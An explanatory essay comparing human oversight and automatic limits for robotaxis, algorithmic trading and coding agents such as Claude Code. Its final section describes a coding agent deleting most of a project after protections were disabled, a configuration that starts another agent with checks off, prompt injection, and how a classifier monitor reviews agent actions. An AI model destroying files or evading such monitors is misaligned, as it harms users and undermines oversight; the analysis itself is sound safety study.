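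By then remote staff had become a political issue. On 3 February Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, wrote to seven companies asking about theirs. The next day Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of its assistants were in the Philippines, and the company later said about half were. Markey's office published his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies had refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo was the only one with remote staff abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of remote staff had no US driving licence. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported at the end of March that Markey had then asked for federal oversight.

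His complaint about secrecy is well founded. Without request rates, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a robotaxi needs help once a day or once a mile. His complaint about distance is weaker. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an assistant abroad, compared with 150 for an assistant in the United States. The extra tenth of a second could matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but it matters little to someone who takes several seconds to answer a question. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the bus was in Michigan.

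Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, rejects the companies' distinction between advising and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that the question is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe enough together. This question is useful because crash statistics can help answer it without first settling how autonomous the car is.

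### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo publishes crash rates for those miles and compares them with the rates for human drivers in the same places. The last two columns of the table below are approximate counts calculated from its figures.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
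|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 180 | 1,020 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 440 |

These are crashes that Waymo's cars were involved in, whoever was at fault. The largest reduction was at intersections, with 15 injury crashes compared with the roughly 404 that human drivers would have had. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half.

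Waymo built the human benchmark from police records for the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It raised the human rate for injury crashes because roughly one in three is never reported to the police. It did not adjust the other two rates, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's advantage still depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo's advantage is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

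Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result, but the crash reports are public, so others can check its work. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison, even over 271 million miles. For injuries, though, the gap is so large that moderate errors in the benchmark would not close it.

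The figures measure how the car and its remote assistants perform together, which is what Koopman wants people to judge. They don't show how much worse the car would do without help. They also omit dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as the January school bus incident.

Waymo removed its specialists because it had come to trust the car and because a taxi with a paid employee behind the wheel saves no labour. These miles, all driven after that decision, support its trust in the car and are a good reason not to put the driver back.

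### Tesla's attentive drivers

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, change lanes and obey traffic signals, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. Drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, have to do the same. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its cars on American roads, to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) recounts this history.

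Two years later, Elon Musk was talking about relaxing Tesla's checks on driver attention. In November 2025 he told shareholders that the company was almost comfortable with letting people text and drive, "because that's really what people want to do". He called it the "killer" application and complained that the car was "a little strict" about keeping eyes on the road, but said Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics first. In December, a user on X asked him whether drivers could text while using the latest version of FSD. "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," he replied. *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text while driving* (Rogelberg, 2025) points out that texting at the wheel was illegal in nearly every state, and that the Model Y owner's manual told drivers using Autopilot not to use their phones.

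Musk was right about what customers want, and letting them text would give them back some of the time they spend supervising. But his condition is hard to follow, because drivers have to watch the surrounding traffic to know what it is doing, and they would be texting instead.

Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, raised a more basic objection. She told Rogelberg that the existing safety assessments would no longer apply if drivers started to text, because they assumed an attentive driver. Her objection also undercuts the statistics Musk planned to consult. Texting would be safe only if the software rarely erred, but a low crash rate with attentive drivers may instead mean that they are good at catching its errors.

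Musk's reply left the formal requirement in place, and Tesla continued to state that both systems require "fully attentive" drivers. But an owner who hears the chief executive approve of texting may reasonably conclude that the company doesn't mean it. Here the stated reason for loosening the check was mainly what customers wanted, with safety data to follow.

In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, asked the US government to act, citing an NBC News report that had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested how well the driver monitoring works when the cabin camera is blocked or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat. The videos suggest that a driver can sometimes fall asleep without the system stopping the car promptly. They cannot establish how common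 sleeping is, since nobody knows how many sleepers went unfilmed or how many of the clips were stunts.

NHTSA already had two investigations of FSD open. One, begun in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. The other covers 3.2 million cars, and the agency escalated it in March 2026 out of concern that FSD may fail to detect poor visibility or to warn the driver. Both investigations concern errors that an attentive driver is supposed to catch, so this is an awkward time to ask drivers to watch the road less.

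### What supervised crash counts can show

Tesla has promoted FSD as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a persistent critic of the company, disputes this. It counts 950 crashes with airbag deployment in Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier. Of the 950 crashes, 414 happened off the highway.

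Crashes therefore rose about 2.7-fold. According to the newsletter, miles driven grew more slowly, so crashes per mile also rose. The share of miles driven off the highway went from 36% to 42%, and city driving is harder, which could explain part of the increase. It cannot explain all of it, because highway crashes alone rose by 160%.

Neither side's numbers measure how the software would perform by itself. A person was supposed to be supervising during every one of these miles, so Tesla's numbers leave out software mistakes that its customers corrected and may include mistakes that its customers made. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported in July on one case of a driver overriding the system. Tesla's supervised rate isn't comparable to Waymo's driverless one, both because of this supervision and because more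 than half of Tesla's supervised miles are on highways, while Waymo's comparison is for surface streets.

### Taking the monitor out of the robotaxi

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat of each car to supervise. The company told Senator Markey that it had operated "a fully autonomous rideshare service" since that date, but for the first seven months the service depended on employees constantly watching the road so that passengers didn't have to.

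Tesla began testing empty cars in December. On 22 January 2026 it started giving rides without a safety monitor, though only in "a few" cars, according to its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) described these as "actual robotaxi rides", which implies that the earlier rides, with monitors, did not fully qualify.

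The rest of the fleet followed slowly. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars appeared to be running without monitors. The founder of Robotaxi Tracker, a website outside Tesla that follows the fleets, based this conclusion on two weeks of observations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026).

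Tesla's safety case rests on a short record. On an earnings call in July, the company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By 3 September the total had passed one million, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). The fleet was then covering about 100,000 unsupervised miles a week, compared with Waymo's four million a week in February.

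An average human driver would have roughly a 30% chance of matching Tesla's record of 380,000 miles without an injury crash. On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.2 over that distance, and if crashes occur independently, the chance of having none is e to the power of −1.2. A million miles without an injury crash would be much better evidence, since an average driver would manage it only about 4% of the time. Serious injuries are rarer, at 0.17 per million miles, so Tesla would need about 18 million miles without one to reach a similar level of confidence.

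The calculation uses a benchmark for the parts of Austin where Waymo drives, and it assumes that a "notable" incident would include any injury. It shows that the miles Tesla advertised in July could not establish that its cars were safer than human drivers, and that Tesla had hardly any such miles in January. It doesn't suggest that the cars are dangerous.

Better evidence for removing the monitors would have been a record of how often they had to intervene in the months before. If they had ridden for hundreds of thousands of miles without once preventing a crash, Tesla would have had good grounds to remove them. The company may well have such a record, but its public claims are about miles driven after the monitors left.

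Tesla also kept a remote check, and it is stronger than Waymo's. In its reply to Markey, Tesla said its operators step in only when the car or a rider asks for help. They can give advice, change the car's path or reboot its systems. As a last resort they can drive the car themselves, starting at no more than 2 mph and going no faster than 10. Tesla allows remote driving so that an operator can move a stuck car without waiting for a recovery crew. "Unsupervised" is therefore a narrower claim than it sounds. Tesla did not disclose how many operators it has or how often they intervene. The Motorhead newsletter counts five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports Tesla has filed with NHTSA.

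Tesla had a strong commercial reason to remove its monitors, and it may also have had supporting evidence that outsiders cannot check. A taxi with a monitor costs at least as much to staff as one with a driver, and Musk's pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of one million robotaxis in commercial operation. Tesla did act cautiously on incomplete evidence, starting with a few cars and taking seven months to extend the change across Austin.

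Waymo does not think driver assistance can evolve into full self-driving, and in August it called the idea a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads the remark as aimed at Tesla. Tesla's million miles without monitors is a partial answer, since some of its cars now drive without the human supervision that failed when Google's commuters fell asleep. Owners of the cars Tesla sells still have to supervise them.

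Tesla's next car, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel, so it cannot rely on an attentive driver if the software proves less capable than Tesla hopes. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that in October this year, Tesla said it might deliver some Cybercabs to customers before the end of 2026, although the owners would not yet be able to use them.

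## Algorithmic trading: automatic limits, kill switches and warnings

A safety monitor in a robotaxi can keep up with the car because it moves at the speed of traffic, but a trading algorithm is too fast for anyone to follow. The algorithm is a program that decides what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and sends the orders itself. By 2010 the fastest could send more than 1,000 orders a second. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each one, a firm would need 30,000 people working at once. Even at one second per approval, it would need 1,000 people, and every order would reach the exchange a second late. That is a very long delay for traders who measure speed in microseconds and pay to put their servers next to the exchange's.

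People checked each order when trading was slow. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's short study *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports that until about ten years earlier, most American exchange trading ran on paper. Customers phoned in their orders, clerks wrote them down and passed them on, and anyone who handled an order could notice that it looked wrong. Checking added almost no work because somebody had to handle the order anyway. Once computers handled the orders, a human check would have been an extra step that slowed trading, so the industry came to depend on automatic limits.

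### The checks on a single order

Suppose a hedge fund's algorithm sends an order to buy 300 shares at $20 each. Only members can trade on a stock exchange, so the order goes in under the name of a member broker. The fund, the broker and the exchange can each run automatic checks on the order.

Price and size limits catch individual orders that are clearly unreasonable. The software compares each order with the current market price and a preset maximum. It would reject an offer of $200 a share if that were far from the market price, or an attempt to buy three million shares if that exceeded the maximum. It would not reject a reasonable order that the algorithm sends 10,000 times by mistake.

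A credit limit can catch that kind of repetition. The broker's software adds the $6,000 to what the fund already has at stake and rejects the order if the total passes a threshold. Brokers have a strong interest in this check because they have to pay if a customer can't.

A message throttle caps how many messages a firm can send in a given period, because an algorithm's messages can do damage even if it buys nothing. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) describes a 2007 incident at Credit Suisse in which a trader changed an algorithm's settings and started a loop. The algorithm sent the New York Stock Exchange 600,000 messages in 20 minutes, about 500 a second, and severely slowed the exchange's message traffic.

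If these limits don't stop a malfunctioning algorithm, the firm can use a kill switch to stop trading and cancel any unfilled orders. The switch does not reverse completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever it bought by mistake.

The exchange can also halt trading in a stock for everyone. American exchanges introduced coordinated halts for individual stocks after 6 May 2010, when prices fell more than 5% in minutes and recovered soon after. Mistyped or otherwise faulty orders triggered halts in Washington Post Company shares that June and Progress Energy shares that September.

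A trading halt mostly harms people who did nothing wrong. In March 2012 a software fault at BATS, then the third-largest American exchange, caused a 9% fall in Apple's share price and a five-minute pause in trading. The pause kept investors from trading at a false price, but it also kept anyone with a good reason to buy or sell Apple from doing so. The harm would grow quickly if many stocks halted together, because investors cannot value a fund accurately without prices for the shares it holds.

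### Naked access

Before 2011, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks beforehand, which traders called "naked access". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) worried that a broker could be legally responsible for trades it didn't know about and couldn't stop. A regulator quoted in Euromoney's *Regulators wake up to sponsored access* compared naked access to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license".

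Customers wanted naked access because it saved them microseconds. "There is a speed advantage to not having ... risk management procedures", said Joseph Mecane, an executive at the company that owned the New York Stock Exchange, in International Business Times' *Naked access trading practice breeds anxiety*. The consultancy Aite Group estimated that naked access made up 38% of American stock trading in 2009, up from 9% in 2005, according to a Reuters report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *“Naked Access” now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009). The 38% figure may be too high, since Lime Brokerage, which warned the SEC about the practice, cited estimates from 10% to 38%.

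Trading firms already had evidence of what could go wrong. In 2008 the futures broker MF Global lost $141.5 million to a rogue trader after removing trade limits to increase speed. The Chicago Fed also describes an American firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, when an employee who did not work with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise it was insolvent.

Watching the trades afterwards was a poor substitute for checking them first. A JPMorgan manager quoted in Euromoney's *Sponsored access and DMA* said that it took at least two minutes to identify a problem, and that some of his clients sent as many as 1,000 orders a second. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* calculated that, at that rate, a faulty algorithm could place 120,000 orders in two minutes, worth $720 million if each was for 300 shares at $20.

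Some brokers refused to offer naked access. Goldman Sachs' *“Naked” Sponsored Access* states that the bank made every customer use its checks and supported regulation to require them. But a broker that insisted on checks could lose customers to one that didn't, and the SEC feared competition would push cautious brokers into offering naked access too.

On 3 November 2010 the SEC (2010) voted unanimously to end unchecked access to exchanges. Its Rule 15c3-5 requires every broker with exchange access to run automatic checks before an order goes in. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes, and with narrow exceptions the broker itself must control the checks. Brokers had to begin complying in July 2011, though the SEC extended the deadline for some requirements to the end of November. The rule covers a broker's own trades as well as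 its customers', so traders could no longer legally skip the checks.

Speeds still differed because some brokers' checks were faster than others'. In *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011), Adam Afshar, the head of an AI-based trading firm, predicted a two-tier market in which brokers traded fast and their customers more slowly. But the delay was already shrinking. *Using Hardware to Speed Up Pre-Trade Risk Checks* (Flanagan, 2012) reported that specialised chips could run the checks in nanoseconds. It quoted an executive at Fixnetix, a technology provider, who said that choices between speed and risk were "a thing of the past".

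He was too optimistic. When researchers at the Chicago Fed interviewed people across the industry in 2012, most of the trading firms that built their own systems said they applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which did not always stop bad orders. Rule 15c3-5 required checks, but firms could still gain a little speed by having fewer of them.

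The SEC estimated that complying with the rule would cost 1,375 brokers a total of $114 million at first and then $113 million a year, or about $82,000 each. Several brokers thought this was far too low and estimated technology costs of $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The rule is still in force. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, the SEC puts the annual cost of outside hardware and software at about $20,500 per broker, the same figure it used in 2010.

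### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Runaway algorithms remained common under the new rule. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and all of the exchanges that the Chicago Fed interviewed had experienced at least one. One firm added checks after its first runaway algorithm, then had a second because of a bug introduced while fixing the first. The most expensive case was at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened, though Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

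Knight had an automated router that divided large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 it updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Knight did not require anyone to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The eighth server still held the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg from sending more orders when it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The 2012 update reused Power Peg's old on-switch for the new feature, so the switch started the new code on seven servers but started Power Peg, without its counter, on the eighth.

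Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight staff that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server began filling 212 customer orders over and over. In about 45 minutes Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. It unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The company eventually lost more than $460 million.

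Knight had many checks, but they were in the wrong places. It screened orders before they reached the router but did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Its price limit did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Knight's main risk monitor depended on a person watching it, gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

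Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources. Technology staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started running on those as well.

This happened a year after Rule 15c3-5 took effect. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the company's controls against the rule and judged them adequate. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC found that Knight had been violating the rule since the first day it applied.

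### What a kill switch would have changed

The Chicago Fed listed a kill switch among the controls that might have contained Knight's loss. A switch operated by a person would have helped only once somebody decided to use it, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Stopping the router would also have stopped genuine customer orders, so the staff, who spent 45 minutes looking for a repair, might have hesitated to use the switch. If they had pressed it after five minutes, and if the loss grew steadily, Knight would have lost about $50 million. It would still have owned the shares it had bought by then, and the faulty code would still have been on the server.

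An automatic limit would have worked much faster. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so software enforcing the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about one second. A limit that tight might have interrupted normal business, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in under a minute. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

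A human check could have prevented the episode. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Knight could easily have had a second technician check eight servers, though it could not have had a person approve four million trades. Approving each action takes little effort when the actions are rare and slow, even if they control millions of fast ones.

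### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading arm made a mistake under much more detailed rules. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) summarises the requirements of MiFID II, the European Union's law on financial markets, whose details for algorithmic trading are in a technical standard called RTS 6. Before a firm installs or substantially changes an algorithm, it must have a senior manager's authority and set trading limits. It must have automatic limits on price, value and volume, and staff who monitor trading as it happens. It must also have "kill functionality" that can cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately.

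On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the value before continuing, but the price feed for that field was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

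A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of these were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss together without scrolling down, and did. One soft block, meant to warn about the total value of the sale, was at the bottom of the list. Because the price was missing, it said only that the value "cannot be found".

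Finally, a box asked the trader to confirm the orders that the hard blocks had not removed, and gave their total value as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". The FCA traced what happened to the 349 orders, one for each company's shares:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them before the trader's final click | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
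| Automatic limits suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, although the regulators say only that the two events coincided. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

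Software stopped or suspended about 94% of the order by value, partly by luck. The $7 billion in the second row failed because data were missing or a market was closed for the holiday. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread sales over the whole day, so most of the remaining orders had not reached the market when the trader cancelled them.

### Hard blocks and dismissible warnings

The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders without requiring anybody's attention. The 646 dismissible warnings removed nothing.

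The design of the pop-up was partly to blame. At three seconds a line, a trader would need more than half an hour to read 711 warnings. Traders had also learned to expect such messages. In November 2020, another trade on the same desk went wrong after a trader closed a warning in the same system. The trader told the bank that these warnings often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. The bank's internal auditors reported that year that nobody was monitoring which warnings traders overrode.

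Better design might not have been enough, though. The final box showed a single figure more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader still approved it. The trader had already seen a value that looked correct and dismissed one warning, and may have treated the box as a formality. The FCA thinks good pop-ups make traders pause and reflect, but both regulators identified a hard limit on the total value of a sale as the main protection against this kind of error.

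The London desk had no such limit, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The New York limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the London order was more than a hundred times as large. The Chicago Fed had already described similar errors at other firms. In 2002 a Bear Stearns trader entered an order to sell $4 billion of shares instead of $4 million, and in 2007 a Morgan Stanley trader entered $10.8 billion instead of $10.8 million.

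Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London 11 days after the incident. The limit would have stopped the entire $444 billion order. But it would not stop a trader who meant to sell $58 million from entering $3.9 billion, so Citigroup still needs other checks for smaller mistakes. Citigroup also cut the limit on each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million.

Citigroup's human monitors did worse than its hard blocks. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't pass them on. Its staff phoned colleagues and read news reports to find out why the market was falling while Citigroup was selling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after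 the trader had cancelled the sale, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while looking at a different risk screen, and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30 after several attempts. Selling had gone on for about ten minutes before anyone at Citigroup knew the bank was responsible. A better kill switch could have shortened only the three and a half minutes that the trader then spent trying to stop it.

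### How automatic limits weaken

Software applies a limit consistently, but people can raise the limit or switch it off. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order if the share price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. The higher threshold may have been sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day of the mistaken sale, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days later.

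Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business changed a cap on the value of their quotes to clients about 985 times without the risk committee approval that the bank's policy required. The traders didn't know about this requirement. The Prudential Regulation Authority treated this as a clear example of the bank breaking its own policy. The traders were able to change a cap that was supposed to restrain them, although the changes don't show that they were trying to take more risk, since only 31 were increases.

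Citigroup also removed a check by accident. In January 2021 it decided to disable some controls in its order router because another system performed the same checks. A software bug disabled others, including one that blocked duplicate orders. Four months later the router began sending orders for one company's shares at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitors received no alert because the control that should have triggered one was off. An outside exchange noticed the problem at 14:27.

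A technology team then asked the trading desk for approval and cancelled the original order by hand, which stopped the rest. The team finished at 14:45, as much as 18 minutes after the exchange had noticed the problem. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 orders a second, each minute of delay added another 36,000.

### Autonomous within limits

These controls limit what trading algorithms can do without making them advisory. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading partly by its "limited or no human intervention", and an algorithm can still send any order within the limits without a person's approval.

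An order that crosses a limit may need a person's decision. On 2 May, Citigroup's software suspended 242 orders, which the bank's monitoring staff had the authority to release. For those orders, the algorithm had in effect become advisory. The lower a firm sets its limits, the more often its staff have to decide whether to release an order. In a volatile market, a 5% threshold could suspend many legitimate orders, which is presumably why Citigroup raised it. These decisions create some of the same pressure as approval prompts in other software, but only for the small share of orders that cross a limit.

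For all other orders, the check takes microseconds or less and needs nobody's attention. Competitors who could avoid that delay had an advantage, but Rule 15c3-5 removed most of it by applying to every broker. It is less clear whether the checks save more money than they cost. The SEC estimated their cost at $113 million a year, in which case they would pay for themselves by preventing one loss the size of Knight's every four years. If every broker spent $1 million a year, which is within the range the industry suggested, the checks would have to prevent three such losses a year. The lower estimate is probably closer for the industry as a whole, since most brokers already had many of the required controls. Neither calculation counts the harm to other investors.

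People still make important decisions about algorithmic trading, most of them before trading starts. They decide which code to install, how high to set each limit and who may change it. These decisions are slow enough for a second person to review.

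## Coding agents: from approval prompts to automated review

A coding agent is far slower than a trading algorithm, so a person can approve its actions one at a time. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users to do this by default. Many of them found ways to avoid the prompts, and a second AI model now gives most of the approvals. Anthropic has published a good deal of evidence that the second model does this better than users did, but as the seller of Claude Code, it has an interest in that finding.

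### From proposed command to prompt

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent's language model can only produce text, so it writes a proposed call, such as a request to run the test suite. A surrounding program, called a harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then proposes another. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that one session can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

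The harness checks each proposed call before it runs. In the order that Anthropic sets out, deny rules come first and block a call regardless of other settings. The session's permission mode comes next and may approve some kinds of action automatically, followed by any allow rules the user has written. If none of these decides the outcome, Claude Code shows the user the command and waits for them to approve it once, approve it and turn off future prompts for similar commands, or refuse it. With these prompts on, Claude Code is in effect an advisory tool.

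The approval prompt shows the command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a build command that triggers a malicious script hidden in a component the project depends on. The script reads the user's private login key, and even an attentive user could not tell this from the prompt.

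### How users got round the prompts

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change them, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

Some users wrote allow rules, which approve a type of command in advance. A rule for the one command that runs the tests is fairly safe, but a rule for every command beginning with "python" also allows programs that delete files or send them over the internet. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. Developers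 can also share their settings across an organisation, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains, so one person's broad rule can apply to everyone there.

The same thing happened at OpenAI with its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

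Users can also turn off all prompts. Claude Code's option for this is called "dangerously skip permissions", and Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage anything important. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed, and that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% includes both people who once silenced prompts about a test command and people who turned off every prompt. The 25% is more worrying, although some of those sessions presumably ran in isolation.

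Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had weaknesses that would allow either. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompts gave them too little information (some reports involved both). One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its deletion protection so it could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. People tend to publicise dramatic losses, so the reports are better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails.

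In October 2025 Anthropic offered a safer way to reduce the prompts. Its sandbox uses the operating system to limit shell commands automatically, much as a trading system might cap the size of a stock order. The commands can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. In the invented example earlier, ninety approvals cancelled out all the time the agent saved on an hour's task. An 84% cut would leave about 14 approvals, and the agent would save 38 minutes.

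But users have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and some legitimate commands fail because the sandbox blocks the network or a file they need. Many harnesses then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also cannot protect files inside the project, because the agent has to be able to change them.

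### Experienced users interrupt more

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of its usage data, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

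This replaces approval of each action with something closer to ongoing monitoring. It probably works well for correcting an agent that has misunderstood the task, but it works less well for stopping a destructive command, which can finish before anyone has read it. Only some of the interruptions were corrections. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changed their behaviour.

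Monitoring also gets harder as agents do more. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By May, Anthropic was warning that users would find it harder to notice an agent going off course as its commands became more complicated, and that watching would be much less effective for people running several agents at once.

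### How auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview, at first only for Team plan customers. It is a form of automated review in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether an action may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the mode as a safer alternative to skipping permissions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, since developers can usually recover earlier versions. Narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule allowing all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest actions skip review.

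The classifier handles most of the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It works in two stages, starting with a quick yes-or-no decision under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the first stage would block the action, the second processes the same material again, with reasoning before the final decision.

That material is the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also leaves out the results of earlier calls, because they may contain instructions that an attacker hid in a web page or file, a technique called prompt injection. The classifier therefore loses some useful context. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

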